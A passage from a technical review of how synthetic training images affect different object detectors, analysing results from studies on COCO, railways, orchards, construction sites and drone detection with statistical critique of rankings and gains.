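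They trained YOLOv8m on every pool from random weights, so pre-training could not influence the results as it had for Faster R-CNN. On real COCO images, its mAP ranged from 0.110 with the worst pool to 0.199 with the best. Training on the 10,000 real images gave 0.246. A second set of 18 pools, made to resemble the VisDrone collection of drone photographs, gave a similar spread.

| Guidance scale | mAP on COCO, six pools | mAP on VisDrone, six pools |
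|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.176–0.199 | 0.170–0.187 |
| 3 | 0.155–0.168 | 0.121–0.141 |
| 5 | 0.110–0.124 | 0.112–0.124 |

The order of the pools on COCO depends almost entirely on guidance. Every pool with guidance 1 beats every pool with guidance 3, and every pool with guidance 3 beats every pool with guidance 5. The other two settings only change the order within these groups.

Nam and colleagues then trained three more detectors on the COCO pools: YOLOv8-s, a smaller version of YOLOv8m; the newer YOLO11-m; and the transformer RT-DETR-l. They were testing their own metric for predicting a pool's value, and they report how well various image distances match each detector's ranking of the pools. They don't report how well the detectors' rankings match each other, but their figures imply a minimum level of agreement.

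One of the distances, FCD, compares a pool with real images using features from the CLIP network. The rank correlation between a pool's closeness to the real images by FCD and the accuracy of the detector trained on it is 0.968 for YOLOv8-s and 0.970 for RT-DETR-l. Since ranking the pools by either detector's accuracy gives almost the same order as FCD, the two detectors' rankings can't differ much from each other.

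To put a number on this, treat each ranking as an arrow, with the rank correlation of two rankings equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.968 is an angle of 14.5 degrees, and 0.970 is 14.1 degrees. The two detectors' arrows are furthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of the FCD arrow, and the angle between them is then 28.6 degrees. Its cosine is 0.878. In general, if two rankings have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other is at least

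ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

So the correlation between YOLOv8-s and RT-DETR-l must be at least about 0.88. YOLO11-m has a correlation of 0.965 with FCD, so by the same formula its correlation with either of the other two detectors is at least 0.87.

The 19 points in these correlations include a real-data anchor that Nam and colleagues added, the official version of each detector trained on the full set of real COCO images. The anchor almost certainly ranks first for every detector, so the correlations overstate agreement on the synthetic pools. If it does rank first for all three, removing it lowers the guaranteed agreement between YOLOv8-s and RT-DETR-l from 0.88 to 0.86.

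That is still high, but the clusters in the table make a high correlation easy to reach. If two detectors both did best with guidance 1 and worst with guidance 5, but ranked the six pools within each guidance group at random, their expected rank correlation over the 18 pools would be 0.89. The guaranteed minimum is below 0.89, so it doesn't show that the detectors agree on anything except guidance.

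The true agreement may well be closer to 1. Nam and colleagues tested 16 standard image distances, some of which match the order of the pools well and some badly. Each distance's correlation with YOLOv8-s is within 0.07 of its correlation with RT-DETR-l. We would expect this if the two detectors ordered the pools in nearly the same way, but it doesn't prove that they do.

Agreement on guidance may be enough for a team tuning a generator. If the team used another detector to choose among these pools and then trained YOLOv8m, it would lose at most 2.3 points of mAP with any pool at guidance 1, but at least 7.5 points with any pool at guidance 5.

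The experiment is much less useful for choosing between a simulator and a diffusion model. All 18 pools came from the same generator and shared the same layouts, so they did not differ in objects, camera positions and labelling the way Virtual KITTI and randomised scenes do.

### Nine detectors and one railway generator

Railway operators need to detect objects on the track but have few photographs of such objects. In *RailSyn*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates a railway scene, plans where an object could plausibly lie or hang, and blends the object in. They added between 100 and 500 of its images to 398 real training images and tested nine detectors on 102 other photographs. They wanted to know whether the images help many kinds of detector, so they varied the amount of data from one source instead of comparing sources.

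The table shows AP averaged over IoU thresholds. DEIM, DETR, RT-DETR and DINO are DETR-style transformers, and the others belong to the YOLO family or derive from it. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Real images only | Best score | Images added for best score | Best gain | Gain with 500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEIM | 46.2 | 49.1 | 500 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
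| YOLO11 | 39.6 | 42.4 | 300 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| YOLO12 | 37.6 | 42.5 | 100 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| YOLO13 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 300 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| YOLO26 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 500 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gold-YOLO | 37.6 | 41.9 | 200 or 300 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| DETR | 47.1 | 49.1 | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| RT-DETR | 47.1 | 49.3 | 400 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| DINO | 42.2 | 44.2 | 400 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Hao and colleagues report that all nine detectors gain "at a suitable augmentation scale", by 3.03 points on average. They chose each detector's scale after seeing its results, which inflates the gains. If the extra images had no effect and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five scores would still be 1.16 points above the true value on average. Fixing the number of extra images at 500 for every detector lowers the average gain to 2.2 points, and averaging over all five amounts lowers it to 1.6.

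The extra images seem to help, since all nine detectors did better with 500 than with none. The evidence that each detector has its own best amount is much weaker. YOLO12 gained 4.9 points from 100 images, lost 1.6 with 400 and gained 1.4 with 500. Nothing about the images obviously explains why 400 should be worse than both 100 and 500, so chance probably accounts for much of the pattern.

With training sets this small, results can vary substantially between runs by chance. Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026), in *SynSur*, trained detectors to find pits in the surface of ball screws, using real images, images of clean metal to which a diffusion model had added pits, and mixtures of the two. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of YOLO26's AP was 0.5 to 0.6 points in some settings and 3.5 points in another, where half of the training images were synthetic. The railway experiment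 has no repeated runs, so we can't tell whether its results would vary as little as the former or as much as the latter.

### Two detectors and several railway sources

Another part of the railway study does compare sources. Hao and colleagues trained DEIM and YOLO11 on the same real training set plus 500 images from one of six pools. Four pools contained generated railway images: their own, and images from Stable Diffusion, the generator Nano Banana, and RFOD23, an earlier railway dataset built with Stable Diffusion. The other two were controls made of ordinary photographs, one from the SODA10M driving dataset and the other from STL-10, a general collection unrelated to railways.

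| Images added | DEIM | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 39.6 |
| RailSyn | 49.1 | 41.6 |
| Nano Banana | 48.6 | 37.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 48.0 | 40.3 |
| STL-10 photographs | 47.7 | 35.9 |
| SODA10M photographs | 46.8 | 36.5 |
| RFOD23 | 46.3 | 39.7 |

RailSyn ranks first for both detectors, but they rank the other pools differently. The Nano Banana images rank second for DEIM and raise its AP by 2.4 points, but they lower YOLO11's by 2.1. A team that chose between Nano Banana and RFOD23 by testing them on DEIM would pick Nano Banana, and YOLO11's AP would then be 2.2 points lower than with RFOD23. The rank correlation between the two detectors, calculated from the table, is 0.49 for all six pools and 0.4 for the four synthetic ones. Two unrelated rankings of six pools would have a correlation of at least 0.49 more than one time in six.

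The result also depends on how closely a predicted box must match the true one. At the single IoU threshold of 0.5, the correlation over the six pools falls to −0.09, although RailSyn still comes first for both detectors. The gap between Nano Banana and RFOD23 for YOLO11 shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.1, so most of that disagreement came from how tightly the boxes fitted.

RailSyn's first place should be discounted somewhat because the same 102 photographs were also used to compare versions of RailSyn. A system that does best among its own variants on a test set has an advantage over outside competitors on that set.

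The two detectors' results disagree in a similar way on those versions. Adding the planning step to the scene generator, without the final blending step, raised DEIM's AP from 46.3 to 48.7 but lowered YOLO11's from 40.4 to 37.4. Over six versions of the generator, the rank correlation between the two detectors' results is 0.32, although the complete version again ranks first for both. If the developers had judged the planning step without the blending step, they could have kept or dropped it depending on which detector they tested.

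The disagreement between DEIM and YOLO11 is plausible, but this experiment can't establish it. Without an interaction between detector and pool, DEIM's lead over YOLO11 would be the same with every pool. It ranges from 6.6 points with RFOD23 to 11.8 with the STL-10 photographs. But if each score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, leads this uneven would be normal even without an interaction, and Kühn and colleagues measured larger variation than that in some of their settings. Oddly, photographs unrelated to railways also raised DEIM's AP by 1.5 points, more than the specialised RFOD23 images did.

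### Several detectors, one source

Studies more often train several detectors on a single synthetic source. Such studies can show that some detectors benefit more than others, but not that a different source would have suited the detectors that benefited less.

The ball-screw experiment is the most careful example because of its repeated runs. Trained on real images, the transformer LW-DETR scored 66.6 AP and YOLO26 scored 65.2. Trained only on synthetic images, they scored 45.6 and 39.3. LW-DETR's lead therefore grew from 1.4 points to 6.3. The standard deviations of the four scores were between 0.3 and 1.1, so this change is too large to be noise.

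LW-DETR coped better than YOLO26 with synthetic images alone, but only YOLO26 gained from adding them to real images. When Kühn and colleagues kept all the real images and added an equal number of synthetic ones, YOLO26 rose 1.5 points to 66.7. LW-DETR didn't improve on its real-only score in any combination. They conclude that the benefit of adding synthetic images depends on the detector. However, YOLO26's gain is small, and it may overstate the benefit because it is the best result from several mixtures and training lengths.

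Kratochvila, Stefansky and colleagues (2026), in *Towards automatic smoke detector inspection*, used two sources of synthetic images but didn't compare them. They wanted a drone to find smoke alarms on high ceilings, so they made training images by pasting alarms into photographs of empty rooms. Half of these images used cut-out photographs of real alarms, and half used renders of three-dimensional models. They trained SSD, YOLOv11 and RT-DETRv2, but every synthetic training set contained both halves, so the results can't show whether any of the three detectors works better when trained on cut-out photographs or on renders. Training on each half separately would have tested this with the same images.

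### Seven detectors in an apple orchard

The largest recorded agreement between detectors is about synthetic versus real images. It comes from *Better Than Real*, a 2025 white paper by Blaga, Scott, Zand and Seekings of the University of South Carolina and Synetic AI, a company that makes synthetic images. According to an account by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, an industry group, the researchers trained seven detectors to find apples on trees: six small YOLO models, from YOLOv3n to YOLOv12n, and RT-DETR-L. They trained each for 100 epochs on either 2,000 photographs from a commercial orchard or 2,000 rendered images, with the same settings throughout.

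All seven detectors did better on real photographs after training on the rendered images. The advantage varied a lot between detectors and reached 34 percent in mAP. Recall rose by up to 22 percent, measured at an IoU threshold of only 0.3 and including boxes with a confidence as low as 0.1.

The agreement among the seven detectors is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be, because six of them belong to one family and all used the same two training sets. The result also depends on which real photographs were used for training. Synetic AI's *ApplesM5*, the public description of the dataset, lists about 300 validation and test images from "external orchards". If the real training photographs came from one orchard and the test photographs from others, the detectors trained on real photographs were tested in an unfamiliar place, and training on more varied real photographs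 might have given better results than training on the renders.

Mixing the two kinds of image didn't reliably help. Compared with using rendered images alone, some detectors gained slightly at the IoU threshold of 0.5, but several lost around 5 to 10 percent in mAP over stricter thresholds. In a separate test, fine-tuning a synthetic-trained detector on a small real dataset lowered its mAP by 13.8 percent. Tremblay and colleagues found the opposite on KITTI, where fine-tuning on 6,000 real images greatly raised accuracy. Their real training and test images came from the same dataset, which makes fine-tuning much more likely to work.

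The study has only one synthetic source, so it can't show whether an apple grower who uses RT-DETR should buy renders from this company or from a competitor.

### One detector, two very different sources

The choice of source can matter far more than the choice of settings within one generator. *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation* compares two unrelated sources with a single detector, YOLOv11n, on photographs of construction sites. One source was a building site modelled in the Unity game engine, with randomised lighting, materials and camera positions. The other was a diffusion model that generated a new image from the outlines in each real training image, so the original boxes could be reused as labels.

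*From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation* reports a detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on 300 photographs not used in training. The detector was trained on pools of 3,000 images and on mixtures in which synthetic images replaced some of the 3,000 real ones. It scored 0.550 when trained on real images only.

| Synthetic share of the training set | Diffusion images | Unity images |
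|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| 25% | 0.500 | 0.408 |
| 50% | 0.494 | 0.335 |
| 75% | 0.497 | 0.199 |
| 90% | 0.457 | 0.199 |
| 100% | 0.385 | 0.045 |

Used alone, the diffusion images score more than eight times as high as the Unity images. Averaged over stricter IoU thresholds, the scores are 0.255 and 0.026, a gap of 23 points. The best and worst of the 18 FLUX pools differed by only 9 points on the same measure, though with a different detector and dataset. A gap as large as 23 points would usually outweigh an interaction of a few points between detector and source, so most detectors would probably agree on which of these two sources is better alone.

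At a 10 percent share, however, the Unity images do better by almost 5 points. The detector is the same in every row, so which source works better for it depends on how many real images it trains on with the synthetic ones. A team that tested each source alone would choose diffusion, and might then use it in the one mixture where Unity did better.

This reversal needs checking before anyone relies on it. Each setting has a single reported score after only 20 epochs. Going from 10 to 25 percent Unity images supposedly cuts mAP by 22 points, even though three quarters of the training set is still real. The results for 75 and 90 percent Unity are almost identical on every measure, which is surprising because the training sets contain 750 and 300 real images, respectively, and may be a mistake in the table.

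The diffusion images reused the layouts and labels of 3,000 real photographs that people had already annotated, while the Unity images needed no annotated photographs. A team without labelled photographs therefore can't make diffusion images this way, even though they are the better of the two sources.

### Which experiments compare detectors across sources

Few of these experiments train more than one detector on more than one synthetic source.

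| Experiment | Detectors | Synthetic sources compared | Training without real images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI driving scenes | 3 | 2 unrelated sources | Yes |
| FLUX pools for COCO | 4 | 18 settings of one generator | Yes |
| Railway, different pools | 2 | 4, plus 2 sets of photographs | No |
| Railway, different amounts | 9 | 1, in five amounts | No |
| Ball screws | 3 | 1 | Both with and without |
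| Smoke alarms | 3 | 1 combination of two kinds | Both with and without |
| Apples | 7 | 1, against real images | Both with and without |
| Construction sites | 1 | 2 unrelated sources | Both with and without |

Only the first three pair each detector with each source. Their results don't contradict one another, because the detectors agreed where the pools were variants from one generator and disagreed where the sources had little in common. But only the KITTI experiment tests unrelated sources without real images in the training set, and it is eight years old and covers only one object class and two sources.

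The training for a better experiment wouldn't take especially long. Five detectors, five unrelated sources and four runs of each combination would make 100 training runs. Nam and colleagues needed 1.3 hours on average to train YOLOv8m on a pool of up to 10,000 images with a single H200 graphics processor. At that rate, the 100 runs would take 130 hours, or between five and six days. Some detectors train more slowly, and making five comparable sources of the same objects would take much longer than training on them.

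## Why a source can suit one detector and not another

A flaw in synthetic images can explain why a source suits one detector and not another only if it harms one more than the other. If wrong textures lower every detector's score by 10 points, the source is equally poor for all of them. So the evidence has to come from at least two detectors, or two versions of one, trained on the same images. Much of the research on why synthetic images fall short uses a single network, often a classifier instead of a detector.

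### Texture and fine detail

A network can recognise a car by its outline, by the look of its paint and glass, or by both. If a source renders outlines well but surfaces badly, a network that relies on surfaces will learn patterns that photographs don't contain, and it should lose more accuracy on real images than one that relies on outlines.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested this idea on classifiers by restricting the information each one could use. They trained and tested one on depth maps, which record each pixel's estimated distance from the camera and so keep shape but not colour or texture. Another, BagNet, uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's overall shape. Training on synthetic images instead of photographs reduced performance less with depth maps than with ordinary colour images, and more with the small patches. Similarly, when the images were filtered,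 performance fell more for classifiers limited to fine detail than for those limited to smooth, large-scale variation. Detailed captions considerably improved the results for shape but hardly changed those for texture and fine detail.

The same images can therefore harm a texture-based classifier more than a shape-based one. But the generators that were best for ordinary classifiers also tended to be best for the other two kinds, so this difference in harm doesn't mean that different sources would work best for each.

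Most of these generators damage fine detail partly because they create a compressed version of an image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs in the same way, trained classifiers on the results, and tested them on untouched photographs. The accuracy of classifiers limited to fine detail fell from 51.6 percent to about 37 percent, while ordinary classifiers lost only 2 to 3 points. The decoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux did almost equal damage, so they can't explain why Stable Diffusion's images are much better for training.

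The best evidence from detectors concerns rendered images. An image can be described as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies for fine detail. Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022), in *PASTA*, found that the strength, or amplitude, of the high-frequency waves varies less in synthetic images than in real ones. Their remedy, also called PASTA, multiplies each amplitude by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation

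σ = (2α√((m² + n²)/(H² + W²)))ᵏ + β,

where m and n are the vertical and horizontal frequencies and H and W are the image's height and width. With their settings of α = 3, k = 2 and β = 0.25, σ rises from 0.25 at the lowest frequency to 2.5 halfway up and 9.25 at the top.

They trained Faster R-CNN on 10,000 street scenes from a video game and tested it on cars in real Cityscapes photographs. The table compares their method with random colour and contrast changes and with RandAugment, which applies randomly selected standard image changes. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

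| Change to the training images | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| Colour and contrast | 51.5 | 52.2 |
| RandAugment | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| PASTA | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| RandAugment and PASTA | 58.3 | 59.9 |

Appearance clearly matters here, since changing only the pixels, while keeping every scene's objects and boxes, raises scores by up to 19 points. The evidence that high frequencies in particular matter is weaker. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues perturbed all frequencies equally, the ResNet-50 detector scored 3.4 points lower than with the full method, so about four fifths of the 16.9-point gain didn't depend on treating fine detail differently.

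The better change also differs between the two backbones. PASTA beats RandAugment by 3.5 points with ResNet-50 but loses to it by 2.0 points with ResNet-101. The backbones are versions of the same network with different depths, so even a small change to a detector might reverse the order of two treatments of the same scenes. However, the table has no repeated runs, so this reversal could be due to chance.

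Transformers seem to gain less than convolutional networks from added variation in fine detail. In classification, PASTA raised accuracy by 7.2 points for a ResNet-101 and 2.0 points for a vision transformer, removing 14 and 5 percent of their respective errors. Transformers also gained less in segmentation. This fits the idea that convolutional networks depend more on texture, but the networks differed in other ways too, and the comparison didn't include detectors.

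A test by Tremblay and colleagues suggests that varying the lighting in synthetic images matters as much as varying the texture. Faster R-CNN scored 73.7 AP on real KITTI images after training on fully randomised scenes. It scored 69.0 without random textures on the cars and 67.6 with fixed lighting. They ran this test on only one detector, so we don't know whether SSD or R-FCN would have lost the same amounts.

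### The detector's own features

The most direct evidence that different detectors need different synthetic images comes from Rozantsev, Lepetit and Fua's *On Rendering Synthetic Images for Training an Object Detector* (2014). They had few real images for training detectors to find drones from the air, so they added rendered images to the real training set and adjusted the rendering separately for each of three detectors.

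The deformable part model (DPM) compares an image with a template made of movable parts. It uses histograms of gradients, which record how strongly brightness changes in each direction within small cells. The AdaBoost detector adds up many simple yes-or-no tests on gradients. The third detector, a small convolutional neural network (CNN), learns its own features.

Rozantsev and colleagues started with a real image of a drone, the same background without the drone, and a rough 3D model. A search program placed the model on the background and adjusted its position, angle, edge blur, motion blur and surface reflectivity, along with the image noise, to bring the render as close as possible to the real image. The researchers then kept the blur, noise and surface settings and varied the pose at random to produce as many new images as they wanted.

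Which synthetic image is closest to a real one depends on how they are compared. Suppose the real drone is dark and slightly blurred. One render has the right darkness but sharp edges, and another has the right blur but is too light. A pixel-by-pixel comparison could favour the first, because the second is too light across the whole drone. A comparison of gradients would favour the second, which would also suit DPM better, because DPM would learn from the first to look for sharp edges that the real images lack.

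They tried five measures of closeness: pixel differences, histograms of gradients, randomly chosen AdaBoost tests, the tests AdaBoost learned from real images, and the outputs of a CNN trained on real images. Each cell gives average precision on real images of drones, then of aircraft.

| Measure used to adjust the renders | DPM | AdaBoost | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.72 |
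| Pixels | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.75 |
| Histograms of gradients | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| AdaBoost tests, random | 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.70 |
| AdaBoost tests, learned | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.83 |
| CNN outputs | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.88 |

On both datasets, each of the three detectors did best with the measure based on its own features. If the match made no difference, this would happen by chance on a given dataset about once in 125 times. Using a measure based on another detector's features could be worse than using no synthetic images. On drones, DPM scored 0.72 with renders adjusted for AdaBoost and 0.84 with real images alone. The detectors' full rankings of the five measures were less stable. The rank correlation between DPM and AdaBoost, calculated from the table, is −0.1 for drones and 0.7 for aircraft.

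Rozantsev and colleagues also removed one rendering effect at a time and readjusted the others. These are the results for drones:

| Effect removed | DPM | AdaBoost | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Edge blur | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Surface adjustment | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Motion blur raised AdaBoost's score by 21 points but didn't improve the CNN's. The best number of renders per real image was about 100 for AdaBoost, 50 for DPM and 15 to 20 for the CNN.

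The experimenters measured this interaction in detectors and manipulated a plausible cause of it. The size of the interaction may be different in current models. DPM and AdaBoost rely on features that people designed, whereas today's detectors all learn theirs, often starting from similar pre-trained weights, so they probably have more in common. The experiment also used small grey images, reported no repeated runs, and used the best number of renders for each combination.

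### Pre-training and frozen layers

A backbone pre-trained on photographs produces features suited to photographs. Further training on renders may replace some of them with features that work only on renders. If so, two copies of one detector could respond differently to the same source, depending on how much their training changed the backbone.

Lepetit, Hinterstoisser and colleagues (2017), in *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, prevented such changes by freezing the backbone and training only the remaining layers. Their training images showed ten household objects, toys and industrial parts, rendered with simple shading and pasted onto photographs of cluttered rooms. Freezing improved results greatly, but unfreezing the backbone later undid some or nearly all of the benefit, even after 1.2 million training steps. Tremblay and colleagues found that freezing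 harmed results when they trained on randomised images of cars. Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023), in *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, found that freezing made no difference to a YOLOv3 detector trained on scenes from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. All the scores below are AP or mAP on real images at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Experiment | Detector and backbone | Backbone trained on synthetic images | Backbone frozen |
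|---|---|---|---|
| Lepetit and colleagues, PtGrey camera | Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | 53.7 | 97.1 |
| Same | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 41.0 | 96.6 |
| Lepetit and colleagues, Asus camera | Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Same | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Tremblay and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | 78.1 | 66.4 |
| Same | R-FCN, Inception-ResNet | 71.5 | 69.4 |
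| Ljungqvist and colleagues, mean of two runs | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 12.3 | 12.3 |

Both of the older experiments tested Faster R-CNN with an Inception-ResNet backbone. Freezing the backbone raised the detector's score by 43 points in one and lowered it by 12 in the other, so the detector's design can't explain the disagreement. The training images are a more likely explanation. Plain renders of ten objects repeat the same surfaces, and a trainable backbone can learn to depend on them. With thousands of random textures, there is no fixed surface to learn, so training the backbone is safer and may help it adapt to cars. Nobody has confirmed this by training frozen and unfrozen copies of one detector on both kinds of image.

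To find out why freezing helped, Lepetit and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of images, with one image showing a real object and the other showing a render of it in the same pose. The frozen backbone produced much more similar features for the two images in a pair than the retrained one did. That supports their explanation, although distances between features also depend on the overall size of the feature values, which retraining can change.

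The scores of exactly zero suggest a more abrupt failure than an ordinary loss of accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages from the training images, may contribute. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tests this in a different task, estimating a satellite's orientation. Recalculating those averages on synthetic images, with all the weights fixed, increased the error on both synthetic and real images.

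The same work shows a limit to freezing. With a frozen backbone, more synthetic images and a richer set of features cut the error on synthetic images from 1.65 to 1.03 radians, but the error on real images lit by a sun lamp fell only from 2.04 to 1.99. Random guesses would be off by about 2.2 radians on average, so the frozen features were of very little use for this task. With an adapted backbone, large gains on synthetic images no longer came with only tiny gains on real ones.

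*UnrealEvent* (2026) tests the opposite arrangement, in which the frozen layers come from synthetic training. Its detector uses event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The researchers trained the detector on synthetic data, then froze the backbone and retrained the head on 2,436 real images. This gave an AP of 0.481 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.501 for a detector trained from scratch on the same real images. Retraining all the layers after synthetic training gave 0.496. The frozen synthetic features were slightly worse than features learned from a small real dataset, with a 95 percent interval for the difference of −0.031 to −0.001.

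Several experiments show that freezing some of a detector's weights changes how much it gains from synthetic images. It is plausible that freezing also changes which source is best, but this is still a guess.

### Which layers differ

Ljungqvist and colleagues also compared the insides of their three detectors. They fed the same 200 photographs through each and compared corresponding layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

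CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y hold the outputs of the same layer in the two detectors, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

When each layer has a single output, CKA is the square of Pearson's correlation. Suppose one detector's layer gives 1, 0 and −1 for three images. If the other's gives 2, 0 and −2, CKA is 4²/(2 × 8) = 1, because doubling every value doesn't change the correlation. If it gives 1, −1 and 0, CKA is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

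One detector was trained on real driving images from BDD100K, and the other two were trained on the game scenes. The table gives average similarities for two random seeds.

| Detectors compared | Backbone | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Real-trained and synthetic-trained | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Real-trained and synthetic-trained with frozen backbone | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.29, 0.31 |
| The two synthetic-trained detectors | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.61, 0.65 |

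The first 13 layers had similarities above 0.9 in every comparison. In the layers that output the boxes, the similarity between real-trained and synthetic-trained detectors was 0.2 or less.

Some of this contrast is unsurprising, since all the backbones started from the same ImageNet weights and the heads started from random ones. The two heads in the last row, which is a partial control, had the same starting weights and training images, and they ended up about twice as similar as heads trained on different datasets. So the training images did affect the heads, but the game scenes and BDD100K differ in their streets, objects and labels as well as in being synthetic or real. Comparing two real datasets would show how much of the difference those other factors cause.

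The frozen backbone still has its ImageNet weights, so comparing the other two with it also shows how much training changed them. The backbone trained on photographs changed more (similarity of about 0.7) than the one trained on game scenes (about 0.84). Synthetic training doesn't seem to have ruined the backbone in this experiment, which fits the finding that freezing it made no difference.

The similarity test used images of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than those in training, because larger ones needed too much memory. Tests on images up to 128 pixels across showed similar patterns in the layers they covered.

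Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a few real images may help so much because they correct how the later layers combine features that were already adequate. If so, detectors with different heads could respond differently to the same source even if they shared a backbone. The results of Ljungqvist and colleagues make this plausible, but they studied only YOLOv3 and so did not test it.

### Object size, crowding and box matching

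Detector families have different heads and matching rules, so the composition of a source could affect them differently even if its pixels were perfectly realistic.

If a source showed only large cars, the small anchors in Faster R-CNN would receive almost no positive examples. But the detector's second stage resizes every region to the same grid before classifying it, so some of what it learned from large cars should still apply to small ones. In SSD and most YOLO models, the separate prediction layers for small objects would learn little except to predict background. DETR can use any of its predictions for any object, but Carion and colleagues found that individual predictions come to specialise in certain areas and box sizes. A source without small objects would not train any of them to specialise in small boxes.

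Crowding might have the opposite effect on how the detector families rank. Suppose the boxes of two parked cars have an IoU of 0.6, and a detector uses non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5. Suppression will delete one of the boxes, however many crowded scenes the detector trained on. DETR doesn't use suppression and learns from examples when two overlapping boxes are two objects. Crowded training scenes could therefore help DETR more than a YOLO model with suppression, and a source with one object per image could harm DETR more.

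These are deductions from the designs, and no experiment described here varies size or crowding while holding appearance fixed for several families. The usual evidence about DETR comes from a different kind of test. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, took detectors trained on COCO photographs and tested them on 6,782 images of the same classes in bad weather or in the form of sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects. More accurate detectors tend to do better on such images too, so they calculated

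effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO.

The factor of 0.45 comes from a line fitted to 11 older detectors. A positive value means a detector does better on the unusual images than expected from its COCO score.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Weather only | Sketches only | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 25.1 | 9.8 | −0.41 |
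| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | 34.2 | 12.8 | +1.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 37.8 | 16.3 | +4.33 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 30.0 | 9.0 | −1.82 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | 30.2 | 10.5 | −1.49 |

DETR has low effective robustness because its COCO-O score is weak relative to its good COCO score. It still scored higher than the ordinary Faster R-CNN on COCO-O as a whole and 5 points higher in bad weather, but lower on sketches. Transformers as such are not the problem, since two transformer backbones, Swin-T and PVTv2-B2, made Faster R-CNN more robust.

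Mao and colleagues suspect the cause is DETR's one-to-one matching or its learned predictions, which may depend too heavily on the training data, but they say the exact reason is unsolved. Changing the head of Faster R-CNN shifted its effective robustness by about 1 point at most, while changing the backbone shifted it by nearly 5 points.

Pre-training alone could also reverse the order of results between COCO and COCO-O. With a ResNet-50 backbone pre-trained using the SwAV method, Faster R-CNN scored 38.6 on COCO and 15.5 on COCO-O. With the MoCo v2 method, it scored 37.5 and 16.7. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, showed the same reversal. ViTDet-H, a detector with a large transformer backbone, was trained only on COCO and ImageNet and had an effective robustness of 7.9. That was the best result without extra data, but it fell outside the top ten, and Mao and colleagues think most of the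 recent progress may come from larger training sets.

COCO-O's results now mainly describe older designs. Its two DETR models date from 2020, its detectors were trained on photographs, and its test images include drawings, which a road camera would not capture. In the recent ball-screw experiment, the DETR-style LW-DETR did better than YOLO26 when both were trained only on synthetic images. DETR's results on sketches are therefore no reason to expect today's DETR-style detectors to do badly after synthetic training.

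### False alarms

A detector learns from a source both what to find and what to ignore. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of Synthetic Data to Replace Real Data*, separated these two effects for detecting people in drone images. They trained RetinaNet on 20 to 200 real images from the VisDrone dataset, with and without synthetic images of people, and tested it on four other drone datasets.

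For each detection they measured how far it lay from the training examples in the network's own features:

d = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Here f holds the features of the detection, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training examples. With a single feature, d is the square of how many standard deviations the detection is from the mean. If the training examples average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a detection at 14 has d = (4/2)² = 4.

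With synthetic images in the training set, the distances of correct detections had a similar distribution on all four test sets, but those of false alarms varied between test sets. The synthetic people seem to have represented real people about equally well everywhere, but they were less consistent in helping the detector reject rocks, shadows and other things that resembled a person in a particular place.

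Lee and colleagues also calculated a version of AP that sorts detections by this distance instead of by confidence. Synthetic images improved this AP most for medium-confidence detections. They helped very little among the most confident detections, because many false alarms there had features close to those of the training examples.

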